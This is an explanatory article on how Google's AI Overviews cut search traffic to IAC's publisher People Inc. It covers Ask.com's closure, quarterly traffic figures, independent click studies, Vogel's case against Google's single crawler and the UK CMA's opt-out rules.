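# Barry Diller and IAC on Google AI Overviews and the Loss of Search Traffic

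## Barry Diller, IAC and a business built on Google traffic

Barry Diller chairs People Incorporated, an American media company called IAC until 2026. He and Neil Vogel, who runs its publishing business, People Inc., accuse Google of using publishers' articles to write AI answers that keep readers from visiting the publishers' sites. Google disputes publishers' account of how its AI features have affected web traffic.

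Diller ran Paramount Pictures and then Fox. In 1995 he bought into Silver King Communications, a string of small television stations with about $40 million in sales. The company merged with a home shopping channel, bought the cable business USA Networks and in 2003 became IAC/InterActiveCorp, as Diller recounts in IAC's shareholder letter of April 2026. Over three decades it owned more than 200 companies. When one grew large enough, Diller usually spun it off as a separately traded company by giving its shares to IAC's shareholders. IAC spun off Expedia, Ticketmaster and, in March 2025, Angi, a marketplace for home repairs.

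IAC came to publishing late, buying the how-to site About.com in 2012. Vogel, who took charge of the site the following year, split it into specialist sites and renamed the group Dotdash. In late 2021 Dotdash acquired Meredith, the magazine company behind *People*, *Food & Wine* and *Southern Living*. The price was $2.7 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *IAC Rebrands as People Inc. in Prep for SEO Doomsday*. The combined company was called Dotdash Meredith until 2025, when it became People Inc. In April 2026 Diller announced that IAC, the holding company, would take nearly the same name.

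By then IAC owned little else. It had sold the care marketplace Care.com in March 2026, and its other big asset was a 26% stake in the casino operator MGM Resorts. Diller had picked MGM because he believed no technology would stop people from going to Las Vegas. According to IAC's results for the first quarter of 2026, People Inc. brought in $386 million of the group's $423 million in revenue, so a drop in the publisher's traffic threatens almost all of IAC's operating business. The company also announced that Vogel would become chief executive of the parent in August 2026, in addition to running People Inc.

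### How a search visit earned money

Google uses a program called a crawler to copy web pages, and it stores the copies in an index. When someone types in a query, such as how long to roast a chicken, Google picks the pages that look most useful and lists them as links, each with a line or two of text. The reader clicks on one and lands on, say, Allrecipes, which People Inc. owns. Neither Google nor the publisher pays the other for the copy or the link, and the publisher benefits from the visit.

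People Inc. can earn money from that visit in several ways. It sells some of the page's advertising space directly to brands in advance and auctions the rest automatically as the page loads, which is called programmatic advertising. If the page recommends a roasting tin and the reader buys it, the retailer pays a commission. In the first quarter of 2026, People Inc. counted about 2.04 billion visits and took in $150.5 million of revenue that depended on them, or roughly seven cents a visit. The business therefore needs a great many visits, because it earns nothing from readers who don't click and testing a recipe costs the same however many do.

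Google's AI features answer a query before the user clicks a link. AI Overviews are AI-generated answers that Google displays above the ordinary links. Google began rolling them out in the United States in mid-May 2024. AI Mode is a conversational version of search in which an AI answer replaces the list of links. Google opened it as a test in March 2025 and to all American users that May. Both features link to sources, but someone who only wants the roasting time can get it without clicking.

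Google had been answering simple questions on its own pages for years before it introduced AI Overviews. On an earnings call in February 2023, IAC's management told analysts that more than half of search traffic no longer left Google. It described the content losing traffic as "commodity content", meaning plain facts that a search engine can display directly, and said that IAC was "kind of past that", according to Insider Monkey's *IAC Inc. (NASDAQ:IAC) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*. In other words, the company thought it had already lost this traffic. AI Overviews then let Google answer questions that used to need a whole article.

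IAC's business with Google went beyond search traffic. Google also supplies the software that publishers use to auction their advertising space, and People Inc. is suing Google over that business. Under a contract that IAC called its Google Services Agreement, Google supplied the advertisements for IAC's own search engine, Ask.com, and shared the proceeds, which could keep that division in business.

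### Ask.com and the Google contract

Ask.com started in 1996 as Ask Jeeves, a site where people could type questions in ordinary English. IAC bought it in 2005 and retired the Jeeves name in February 2006, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Ask.com Shut Down After Almost 30 Years* (2026). The site never came close to catching Google. By 2010 IAC had cut back its search product to focus on questions and answers, and Diller admitted that year that Ask.com could not compete with Google, according to *Farewell, Jeeves*, a news report on the closure.

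IAC's search division was a good source of cash for a long time. Joey Levin, IAC's chief executive until early 2025, called it "our free cash flow machine" in the shareholder letter of August 2023. But his profit forecasts for the division were already shrinking. In the November 2023 letter, he expected it to make $40–45 million that year in adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other costs. The forecast for 2024 was $20–40 million in the February 2024 letter and had fallen to $15–20 million by that November. The first drop came three months before Google launched AI Overviews, so AI Overviews cannot have caused it.

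In May 2025 Christopher Halpin, IAC's chief operating and financial officer, told investors that the company had renewed its contract with Google and that search was "showing signs of stability", according to AllMind's *IAC Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). But six months later IAC reported that the division's third-quarter revenue had fallen 41%.

Reuters published two different explanations for the 41% fall, which matters to anyone who wants to cite Ask.com as a business harmed by AI search. The first report, by Varghese (2025), *IAC misses quarterly revenue estimates on continued decline in search unit*, attributed the fall to people getting their answers from AI Overviews without clicking through. In an updated version under the same headline, Varghese and Babu reported IAC's explanation that changes to Google's algorithm and policies had reduced the search division's marketing through affiliates,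 outside partners paid to bring visitors to a site. They still mentioned AI Overviews, but as the reason for lower advertising revenue at People Inc.

The update is the better guide, because IAC gave the same explanation for the following year's first quarter, when the division's revenue fell from $70.3 million to $17.1 million. IAC blamed frequent algorithm changes and policy updates for an 80% drop at Ask Media Group, the larger part of the division. It did not mention AI Overviews there, though it did under People Inc. in the same document. Google's decisions therefore hurt both businesses, but in different ways.

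According to Halpin, in Stock Alarm's (2026) transcript of the May 2026 earnings call, Google gave notice in late 2025 that it would not renew the contract on the existing terms. The two sides negotiated through the first quarter of 2026, and IAC concluded that it could not count on making a profit under the new terms Google offered. AdExchanger's *People Inc. Looks Inward For Growth As Its Search Traffic Downsizes* reports that Diller was blunter on the same call and blamed the shutdown on Google's refusal to renew. The two accounts are compatible, but Halpin's shows that Google did make an offer. A healthier business might have been able to accept it, but this one had earned only $3 million on $70 million of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and Halpin conceded that it had "lived on well past many expectations".

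The agreement expired on 30 April 2026 after a one-month extension, and Ask.com closed the next day. The notice on its home page did not mention Google. It said IAC was leaving search as the company "continues to sharpen its focus" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

Four days later, on the earnings call, Diller was less diplomatic. "I've said for a decade and more," he told investors, that "we all are serfs on the property of the monopoly of Google." (Press Gazette (2026) gives the wording as "property and land".) A serf lives and works on a lord's land, on the lord's terms. The comparison is nearly literal for Ask.com, since Google supplied its advertisements and set the rules on how it could find visitors. It fits People Inc. less well, because the publisher owns its brands and articles but lacked control over the search traffic that brought many of its readers. The word "monopoly" has some legal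 support. One federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, and another ruled in April 2025 that it had illegally monopolised parts of the market for advertising technology.

### What IAC told its shareholders, 2023 to 2025

Diller may well have been saying this for a decade, but investors who relied on IAC's quarterly letters would have seen little of it. Levin signed those letters, and his tone was much calmer than his chairman's.

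Diller and Levin responded differently in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. In April, Diller urged the whole media industry to forbid AI companies from scraping its work until there was some system of payment. Otherwise, he warned, "all will be lost", as Fortune (2023) reported. In IAC's shareholder letter that May, Levin agreed about payment, writing that work without compensation was "not sustainable (and un-American)" and that "we will defend our property". But he thought fears for the publishing business were overdone. He argued that chatbots came with warnings not to rely on their answers, whereas IAC's brands tested what they published, and he expected a flood of cheap machine-written text to make trusted names more valuable.

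Levin also wrote that search engines had sent virtually all their users to outside websites ten years earlier, but that by 2023 Google was sending fewer than half. He argued that IAC had grown despite that change and so could survive AI too.

He wrote nothing about AI in search in his next three letters. When he discussed Google in February 2024, he wrote about its plan at the time to phase out cookies, the small files that advertisers use to track people between websites. Levin welcomed the plan because Dotdash Meredith had an advertising product, D/Cipher, that worked without cookies.

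AI reappeared in IAC's letters in May 2024, as good news. Dotdash Meredith had signed a deal under which OpenAI would use its articles and show them, with links, in ChatGPT's answers. Levin presented the partnership as a model for the future. He wrote that some large technology companies might resist for a while, but he expected most to follow, "driven by either reason, reputation, litigation, or regulation". The letter was also the first in the series to include competition from generative AI in the legal list of risks at the back. Two years later, Vogel still singled out Google as the only AI search provider with which the company had had no meaningful licensing talks.

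One week after that letter, Google launched AI Overviews. Levin first reported on them in IAC's August 2024 letter, calling their effect on traffic "negligible". He wrote that Google searches produced less than half of Dotdash Meredith's visits, and that AI answers appeared on roughly 15% of searches in its subjects, most often in health, technology and finance. Readers clicked through only slightly less when an AI answer was present. He joked that his brands recommended rocks and glue for art projects, referring to early AI Overviews that had suggested eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. He added that it was early and that "the past isn't prologue". He also praised Google for taking "the wisest course" in abandoning its plan for cookies.

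By the time of IAC's November 2024 letter, AI answers had spread to roughly 20% of the relevant searches. Levin still called the effect on overall traffic "minimal", and at that point the figures supported this, with visits to the publisher's main sites up 14% from a year earlier. But he also said that finding readers in more places had become a major focus, and that the company remained "vigilant" about its intellectual property.

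Levin wrote his 37th and last letter for IAC in February 2025. In it he described a chance to "cut out the middleman" in both advertising technology and audience, and to deal with readers directly, but he did not mention AI Overviews. He then left to chair Angi, with Diller, Halpin and the chief legal officer, Kendall Handler, in charge at IAC.

In his own letter to shareholders in April 2026, Diller claimed that the company had recognised "the coming reality of zero search traffic years ago". Levin's letters only partly support this. They show a publisher working to widen its sources of readers from 2024 on, but a prudent company would do that whether or not it expected search to fail. Levin did not predict in any of the eight letters from May 2023 to February 2025 that search traffic would disappear, and in the two where he gave figures on AI Overviews, he told investors that they had hardly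 made a difference.

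## How AI answers cut visits, and what People Inc.'s figures show

Levin had called the effect of AI Overviews minimal in 2024, but by November 2026 Google was sending People Inc. 70% fewer visits than two years before, according to AdExchanger's *With Search Traffic Down 70%, People Inc. Bets On Revenue*. AI Overviews probably explain a good part of that loss, but the company's own figures make it hard to attribute all of the loss to them.

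### From an AI answer to a missing advertisement

An AI Overview usually takes the best position on the page. In searches that Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded early that year, more than 80% of the AI Overviews appeared above every ordinary link. The first three links lose the most clicks, which is bad news for a publisher that had worked for years to reach the top of Google's results. ("We got very good at Google," Vogel told investors in August 2025.)

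When fewer people open a publisher's pages, the publisher has less advertising space to sell. Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal* reports that People Inc.'s advertising revenue fell 3% to $161 million in the third quarter of 2025. Vogel called the dip "volume not rate-related", meaning that it came from having fewer ads to sell rather than from lower prices.

Higher advertising prices then made up for some of the lost visits. In the second quarter of 2026 People Inc. had 22% fewer visits than a year earlier, but its advertising revenue was flat, according to *Open Marketplace Programmatic Revenues Grow* (Cross-Kovoor, 2026). Tim Quinn, the publisher's chief financial officer, attributed this to selling space on its websites in packages with social media and live events, and to advertisers paying more for good pages because there were fewer of them. A quarter later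 visits were down 26% and digital advertising revenue had fallen 8%, as *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026) reports. Losing visits does reduce People Inc.'s advertising revenue, but that revenue has fallen much more slowly than its traffic.

### The figures, quarter by quarter

People Inc. measures its traffic in core sessions, which are visits to the 19 sites in which it invests most. AdExchanger's *People Inc. Has A New Name* gives the figures for the second quarters of 2023 and 2025, and its *People Inc. Says Who Needs Google?* covers the end of 2025. Tobitt (2026), in *Beyond websites*, gives Google's share for the first quarters of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and Digiday's *People Inc. CEO* gives it for the second quarter of 2026. The session count for that last quarter, about 1.71 billion, is an estimate based on the previous year's 2.2 billion and the 22% annual fall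 that Digiday reports.

The second-to-last column shows AI Overviews penetration, the share of People Inc.'s tracked search terms for which Google displays an AI Overview.

| Quarter | Core sessions | Change in a year | Google's share | AI Overviews penetration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 1.99bn | – | 52% | not launched | AdExchanger |
| Q1 2024 | – | – | 55% | not launched | Tobitt |
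| Q1 2025 | – | – | 34% | about 35% | Tobitt; AdExchanger |
| Q2 2025 | 2.2bn | – | 28% | about 55% | AdExchanger |
| Q3 2025 | 2.17bn | −6% | 24% | – | Rijo; Digiday |
| Q4 2025 | – | −13% | about 30% | – | AdExchanger |
| Q1 2026 | – | −17% | 25% | almost 70% | Tobitt; AdExchanger |
| Q2 2026 | about 1.71bn (estimate) | −22% | 21% | – | Digiday; AdExchanger |
| Q3 2026 | 1.61bn | −26% | about 17% (estimate) | 82% | Rijo |

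The "about 30%" for late 2025 is a round number from an earnings call. The figure was 24% in the quarter before and 25% in the quarter after, so the 30% is weak evidence of a rebound.

Sources give two figures for AI Overviews penetration in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo takes 82% from the company's earnings presentation. A Japanese trade report, 久遠 (2026), *People Inc.、検索流入70%減でも増収 非セッション型収益が全体の43%に*, gives 90%, which it attributes to Vogel and to AdExchanger's coverage. The 82% figure is better because it comes from a document the company prepared for investors, while the 90% is a second-hand report of a remark. Both figures measure penetration by search term, giving a rare term the same weight as one that thousands of people type every day. AI Overviews could therefore appear on a larger or smaller share of the actual searches that matter to People Inc.

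Company executives have also given several different starting points for the decline:

- **90%.** Vogel said in August 2025 that a few years earlier Google had supplied "90% of the traffic on the open web". This was a claim about websites in general, so it can't serve as the starting point for People Inc.
- **About 70%.** Vogel's figure for People Inc. itself "five years ago", from the call in early 2026. That takes it back to before the Meredith merger.
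- **60% to 65%.** These figures describe the time of the merger in 2021. Digiday has 60%, and one of Vogel's colleagues gave 60–65% for all organic (unpaid) search, according to Briefly's *How People Inc. is prioritizing traffic and revenue diversification*. Organic search includes Google's rivals, which may explain some of the gap.
- **54%.** Vogel's starting point on the November 2025 call, as Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings* reports. It fits the quarterly figures for 2023 and early 2024.

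A fall from 54% to 24% and a fall from 70% to 24% both fairly describe People Inc., but the fall from 70% includes several years before AI Overviews existed.

### Google accounts for about half of the missing visits

Google's share of People Inc.'s visits fell partly because visits from other sources grew until 2025, so the drop in share doesn't measure how many visits Google stopped sending. Google sent about 1.03 billion visits in the second quarter of 2023 (52% of 1.99 billion) and about 0.62 billion two years later (28% of 2.2 billion). Over the same period, visits from other sources rose from about 0.96 billion to 1.58 billion, more than making up the loss.

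The next year was quite different. In the second quarter of 2026 Google sent about 0.36 billion visits, which is 21% of 1.71 billion. Setting the two years side by side:

- Visits from Google fell from 0.62 billion to 0.36 billion, a loss of 0.26 billion.
- Visits from other sources fell from 1.58 billion to 1.35 billion, a loss of 0.23 billion.
- Total visits fell by 0.49 billion, so Google accounts for about 53% of the decline.

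Because all of these inputs are rounded, Google's share of the loss could be anywhere from about 46% to 60%. The result also implies that visits from Google fell by about 42%, close to the 40% that People Inc. reported, so the calculation should be roughly right.

The same method gives the estimate for the third quarter of 2026. AdExchanger reports that Google referrals fell 22% in that quarter. If that is a fall from the previous quarter's 0.36 billion, it leaves 0.28 billion, or about 17% of the 1.61 billion sessions. If it is a fall from the year before, Google's share would be about 25%. But that would fit a 70% loss over two years only if Google had supplied almost 60% of visits in the third quarter of 2024, and Levin told shareholders that August that it supplied less than half. On both readings, the fall in Google referrals accounts for less than half of the 26% drop in sessions.

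People Inc. attributed the third-quarter decline primarily to "AI-oriented search and content discovery experiences" (quoted by Rijo). This category is broader than AI Overviews and could include chatbots or the feeds that recommend articles on people's phones, which may account for the other lost visits. Publishers' traffic from one such feed, Google's Discover, has also been falling faster, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*. If People Inc. counts Discover separately from search, then Google is responsible for more of the decline than the arithmetic above suggests. Search losses may also reduce direct visits later, since a reader who never finds Allrecipes through Google won't come back to it directly the following week.

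Part of the decline may not be specific to People Inc. Visits to the million most popular websites have fallen 12.2% since 2022, even though 24% more people are online, according to an analysis by the research firm SparkToro that Rijo (2026) reports in *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users*. Rijo lists apps, AI answers and unusually high traffic during the pandemic among the possible causes. By contrast, overall traffic held steady at North American publishers that use the analytics company Chartbeat, even as search fell from 21% to 12% of their page views in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*. People Inc. also kept its overall traffic steady as search's share fell, but only until mid-2025.

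### What the timing suggests

Vogel dates the decline to before AI Overviews. He told investors in August 2025 that Google had begun to send publishers less traffic "coming out of the pandemic". The early figures support this, as Google's share of traffic fell from 60% or more in 2021 to 52% by mid-2023, a year before AI Overviews launched.

The share then held steady, at 55% in early 2024, before dropping to 34% within a year. This was the steepest fall in the table, and AI Overviews arrived during it. But they were still fairly rare in 2024, going by Levin's figures, and appeared for only about 35% of the company's search terms by the first quarter of 2025. Growth from other sources explains some of the drop in share. Changes to Google's ranking algorithm may also have contributed, though IAC's explicit complaints about them in its 2025 and 2026 results concerned Ask.com's division.

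People Inc. was also changing what it published. Tobitt describes a major move away from "evergreen" articles, the recipes and explainers that can attract searches for years, and towards new reporting. This may well have been a sensible response to AI search, but it could also explain some of the later fall in search visits.

### What independent studies found

In the best-known study of AI Overviews, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that people who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary link 8% of the time, about half the rate of those who didn't see one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which used a month of browsing by a panel of the same size and probably the same data, found that people clicked on a link cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview.

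However, Pew compared different searches, and Google decides which ones get an AI Overview. If Google favours simple questions, people might have clicked fewer links in those searches anyway.

Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. A control group of 396 used Google as normal. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode. Over 95% of participants in the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

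Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw it averaged 0.38 clicks to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it, a reduction of 38%. People clicked on no outside website in 72% of these searches when the AI Overview was shown and 54% when it was hidden. On searches where Google had no AI Overview, the two groups behaved about the same, as expected if AI Overviews were causing the difference. A June revision put the reduction at 39.8%, according to PPC Land.

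Hiding the AI Overviews didn't make people less satisfied with their searches. People who saw the overviews didn't search more often, so extra searches didn't make up for the lost clicks. Clicks to publishers were even lower in the AI Mode group, but Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because so many participants dropped out or found ways around the extension.

This is strong evidence that AI Overviews take clicks from websites. It is weaker evidence for the size of People Inc.'s loss, because the participants were paid volunteers using Chrome on desktop computers, and the results are averages across every kind of site. The study did not cover phones, where an AI Overview can fill the screen.

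In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages, before and after AI Overviews launched in the United States. Readers in the other languages presumably did not yet have AI Overviews. AI Overviews reduced traffic to the English articles by about 15%, according to the summary in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Agarwal and Sen point out that this design cannot rule out that something else reduced English-language traffic at the same time.

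The experiment allows a rough check of People Inc.'s case. If AI Overviews appeared on 82% of the searches that matter to the company and each removed 40% of the clicks, its visits from Google would fall by about 33% (0.82 × 0.40). They fell by 70% in two years. To explain that whole drop, each AI Overview would have to remove about 85% of the clicks, more than twice the effect that Agarwal and Sen measured.

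An effect that large is possible for recipes and household tips, which an AI can often answer completely. But it's more likely that AI Overviews caused a large part of the loss and that other things, such as AI Mode, chatbots, ranking changes and the company's own shift in content, caused the rest.

### Other publishers' losses and Google's reply

Other publishers have lost search traffic too. Google Search traffic to publishers fell 34% in a year, according to Chartbeat data reported in Axios' *The digital world disruption* (2026), and Southern reported in September 2026 that the annual decline had grown to 40%. The American digital publisher Ziff Davis lost about 37% of its organic Google referrals, according to Southern's *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (2026).

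Rijo (2026) reports in *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* that Ziff Davis also found its content had appeared in AI Overviews 2.7 billion times, ten times its number of clicks. An appearance without a click is not necessarily a lost visit, because most people who see an ordinary link don't click on it either.

DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, told Britain's competition regulator in 2025 that AI Overviews had cut its click-through rate by as much as 89%. That figure is for the worst cases, and DMG Media was asking the regulator to act against Google. A loss that large across all of People Inc.'s searches would be enough to explain its 70% decline. But a survey by the trade body Digital Content Next, which *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites, found a median decline in Google referrals of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025.

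People Inc. has lost an unusually large share of its search traffic for a publisher of its size. Axios reports that large publishers lost 22% of their search referrals over two years, while small ones lost 60%. The most likely reason is that People Inc. covers cooking, health, home and personal finance, which prompt questions that an AI Overview can answer.

Google disputes that visits to websites have fallen overall. In August 2025 Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote on the company's blog that total organic clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", after which the user doesn't quickly return to the search results. She wrote that some sites were losing traffic and others gaining it as people looked for forums, videos and first-hand accounts. Google also said that Pew's study used a flawed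 method and unrepresentative searches.

Reid's claim about total clicks could be true even if People Inc. is right about its own traffic, because clicks that Allrecipes loses may go to Reddit or YouTube. But the claim is hard to check because Google published no click counts with it. Reid also made it when AI Overviews appeared on just over half of People Inc.'s search terms, before the steep declines in Chartbeat's data.

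Reid's point about click quality has had less scrutiny. Agarwal and Sen's April draft left out how long people stayed on the sites they clicked through to and whether they went straight back to Google, so it can't confirm or refute her claim. Even if she is right, better clicks only partly make up for fewer visits when a publisher depends on advertising. If a reader opens a recipe, checks the oven temperature and leaves after ten seconds, that visit counts as a low-quality click by Google's definition, but People Inc. has still shown the reader some advertisements.

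## One crawler for search and AI: Vogel's case against Google

People Inc. still lets Google copy its pages, even though Google uses them to write answers that keep readers away. Vogel says the company has had little choice, because Google gave publishers no good way to refuse AI and stay in search. His complaint was largely fair in September 2025, when he called Google a "bad actor", but Google has since changed its controls.

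### How a site refuses a crawler

A website gives crawlers instructions in a text file called robots.txt. Each crawler has a name, so a publisher can allow Googlebot, Google's main search crawler, and disallow GPTBot, which collects training material for OpenAI. But the file is only a request, and a crawler that ignores it can still copy the pages.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, can enforce the refusal by withholding pages from unwanted crawlers. An AI company that wants the articles then has a reason to ask for a licence. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025.

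Googlebot collects pages for both Google's search results and its AI answers, so neither method can separate the two. Cloudflare can block Googlebot, but it can't control how Google uses a page after copying it.

Google did offer two narrower tools before 2026:

- **Google-Extended** is an instruction in robots.txt. It withholds a site's pages from Google's Gemini chatbot and from the AI models that Google sells to developers. It did not keep pages out of AI Overviews or AI Mode, which Google treats as part of search.
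- **Nosnippet** is a tag in a page's code. It does stop Google from using the page's text in AI Overviews, but it also removes the lines of text under the ordinary link, which help readers decide whether to click.

A publisher could therefore opt out of AI Overviews and stay in search, but only with a less detailed listing that would probably attract fewer clicks. Vogel's argument omits this option.

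### The "bad actor" argument

Vogel made his case at Fortune Brainstorm Tech, a technology conference, in September 2025. Roberts (2025), in *Google’s AI is the ‘worst’ for stealing content, says People CEO*, reports his remarks. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Google uses publishers' articles to write answers that compete with those articles.
2. Google doesn't pay for this use, while some other AI companies do.
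3. A publisher that blocks Google's crawler loses its search visits as well.
4. Google is therefore a "bad actor", whereas OpenAI, which pays, is a "good guy".

The evidence on competition mostly supports Vogel, since hiding AI Overviews in Agarwal and Sen's experiment sent more clicks to websites. Google has publicly responded that its AI tools create "new opportunities for content and businesses to be discovered", according to *Google got caught saying the open web is in ‘rapid decline’* (Lichtenberg, 2025). That may be true for some sites, but it doesn't help a publisher whose visits from Google are falling.

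Vogel's point about payment is true of People Inc., but Google does pay for some content. It licensed Reddit's posts in 2024 and the Associated Press's news for Gemini in 2025. Vogel's labels for AI companies mostly describe how each has treated People Inc., and his examples of better behaviour are mixed. He cited Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over books, but Anthropic paid that money to end a lawsuit, not to license the books in advance. *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI, which Vogel called a "good guy", for training on its articles without permission or payment. OpenAI calls the suit baseless.

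Vogel's complaint about the crawler was the strongest part of his case. At the time, Google supplied 25% to 30% of People Inc.'s visits, and he said the company could not afford to block its crawler. Janice Min, who runs the entertainment news company Ankler Media and spoke on the same panel, had blocked all AI crawlers. But Ankler sells newsletters, so it depends much less on search traffic.

Vogel credited blocking with bringing other AI companies to negotiate, but the timing only partly supports this. People Inc. signed with OpenAI in May 2024, more than a year before Cloudflare began blocking by default, so Cloudflare's policy can't explain that deal. The Microsoft agreement, announced in November 2025, fits his claim better. But Microsoft was building a marketplace for AI content, and Digiday reported that Vogel told investors the company had "committed to paying for content", so it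 might have negotiated with People Inc. anyway.

Google declined to comment on Vogel's remarks.

### The threat to block Google

Vogel pressed the charge at the Cannes Lions advertising festival on 23 June 2026, as Axios reported in *People Inc. CEO accuses Google of abusing its market power*. Tobitt's *People Inc not blocking Google ‘at the moment’* (2026) reports that in July he told *The Wall Street Journal* that "blocking them entirely" was "100% on the table".

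He was more cautious with investors on 4 August. He said People Inc. was "clearly not turning this off now", though blocking was "a tool that we can use". The company would like to keep its articles out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, he said, as it would with any company that had no deal with it. But Digiday quotes him as saying that "if we were to turn off AI, we would turn off search". The aim was "a fair economic deal for the use of our content".

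People Inc.'s figures show why Vogel hesitated. Tobitt reports digital revenue of $289.9 million for the second quarter of 2026, of which 57%, or about $165 million, depended on website traffic. Google sent 21% of the visits to the main sites, so if its visitors are worth about as much as others, blocking it would put roughly $35 million a quarter at risk. People Inc.'s adjusted EBITDA for the quarter was $73.3 million. The real loss could be smaller, since some readers would reach Allrecipes directly or another way, but few of the publisher's costs would fall with the traffic.

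A publisher can also block Google from part of a site. In August 2025 the personal finance site WalletHub removed 40,000 pages from Google's index, Lichtenberg reports, and WalletHub's chief executive accused Google of plagiarism and content theft. People Inc. could do the same with pages that already get few visits from Google. That would risk less revenue than blocking Google from the whole site, but it would also put less pressure on Google.

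### What the British regulator ordered

Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), had already acted by the time Vogel spoke to investors. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, a legal designation that lets the CMA set rules for a powerful company's conduct. On 3 June 2026 it used that power to impose rules on how Google treats publishers.

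In its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA considered making Google separate its search and AI crawlers but rejected this in favour of an opt-out. Tobitt incorrectly writes that the CMA told Google to separate them.

Many publishers had wanted separate crawlers. The BBC, Guardian Media Group and DMG Media were among those who told the CMA that an opt-out would work less well, partly because publishers would find it harder to trust that Google was respecting their choice. One trade association pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI already ran separate crawlers. Google replied that separation would be an extreme remedy that would have high costs and greatly disrupt search.

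The CMA concluded that a separate crawler and an opt-out would be about equally effective, but that an opt-out would cost much less. Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, and Google's other crawlers for less than 8%, so their existence did not show that Google could cheaply run a second crawler on Googlebot's scale. The extra crawling would also put a small load on each website, which would add up across the web. The regulator would have to monitor Google under either remedy, because even with separate crawlers Google could still pass pages from one internal system to another.

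Vogel objected to the single crawler because it forced publishers to accept the use of their work in search and AI together. An opt-out can separate those uses even if one crawler still collects the pages, as long as Google honours it.

Under the requirement, publishers must be able to refuse both main ways in which AI systems use articles. In training, a company adjusts a model using large amounts of text. In grounding, the system looks up pages when someone asks a question and bases its answer on them. Google doesn't have to remove material it has already used to train a model, and it may still use copies of withheld articles that appear in open-source datasets.

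Google must not rank a site lower in ordinary results for opting out, and the CMA added a rule against retaliating in other countries. Google must also credit its sources clearly and give publishers figures on how people use their work in AI answers. These duties took effect after six months, on 3 December 2026. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers in search.

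The rules apply to answers shown to users in the United Kingdom, wherever the publisher is based, so they protect People Inc. when someone in London searches for a recipe but not when someone in Chicago does.

Google objected to several of these duties, saying that some of the proposals could "place Google under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". It also opposed giving publishers separate choices on training and grounding outside search. It argued that publishers could then accept grounding to keep their traffic while refusing the training that makes AI products possible, which it called free-riding. Publishers could say the same of Google, which uses their articles without paying for them. The CMA did not require Google to offer the separate choices.

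### Google's new control

Google began testing its opt-out, the Search generative AI control, on the day of the CMA's decision. The control is a setting in Search Console, Google's free service for managing a site's presence in search. It lets owners include or exclude each site from Google's AI features, and Google includes every site by default, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*.

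A site that opts out disappears from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover, so it gets no visits from those features. Google also stops using the site's pages to ground those answers. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google promises that opting out won't affect a site's ranking elsewhere in search. The site also stays in the ordinary Discover feed, but the control does not cover the Gemini app, according to 9to5Google. A publisher that wants to refuse Gemini must also use Google-Extended.

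| Tool | What it withholds from AI | Cost in search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot | New copies of the site's pages for search AI | Most or all visits from search |
| Google-Extended | Pages used for Gemini and Google's AI models for developers | None |
| Nosnippet | A page's text in AI Overviews and AI Mode | The text under the ordinary link |
| Search generative AI control | The site's links and content in Google's AI search features | Visits from those features |

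Only some site owners had the control at first. On 31 August, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* that Google was rolling it out worldwide. Almost four weeks earlier, Vogel had told investors that turning off AI meant turning off search. Except for nosnippet, that may have been true of the tools available to People Inc. at the time, but it is no longer true.

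People Inc. has not announced that it has opted out. Rijo reports that Diller's statement with the third-quarter results in November was about simplifying the company and investing in its own stock.

### How much of the complaint survives

A publisher can now keep its content out of Google's AI answers without losing its ordinary search listing, a choice Vogel said Google had denied him. Outside Britain, that choice depends on Google continuing to offer it, because the CMA's rules do not cover American users.

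Opting out also won't bring back most of the lost visits. If Allrecipes withdraws, Google can still write an AI Overview about roasting a chicken from other recipe sites, and that answer will still appear above the link to Allrecipes. Agarwal and Sen's experiment removed the whole AI Overview, which no single publisher can do by opting out. Many publishers would have to withdraw before Google ran short of good sources for an ordinary recipe.

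On the other hand, People Inc. might not lose much by leaving, because people rarely clicked the links cited in AI summaries in the 2025 browsing data. Google has since made those links more prominent, so they may now get more clicks.

The decision is harder because the control is all-or-nothing, so a publisher can't, for example, leave AI Overviews and stay in AI Mode. Publishers asked the CMA for a separate choice on each feature, partly because AI Overviews are so prominent in search that publishers might feel unable to give them up. The CMA decided that separate choices would make the controls too complicated. The page-level controls due in March 2027 may be more useful to People Inc., which could withhold an exclusive celebrity interview and leave its basic cooking advice available.

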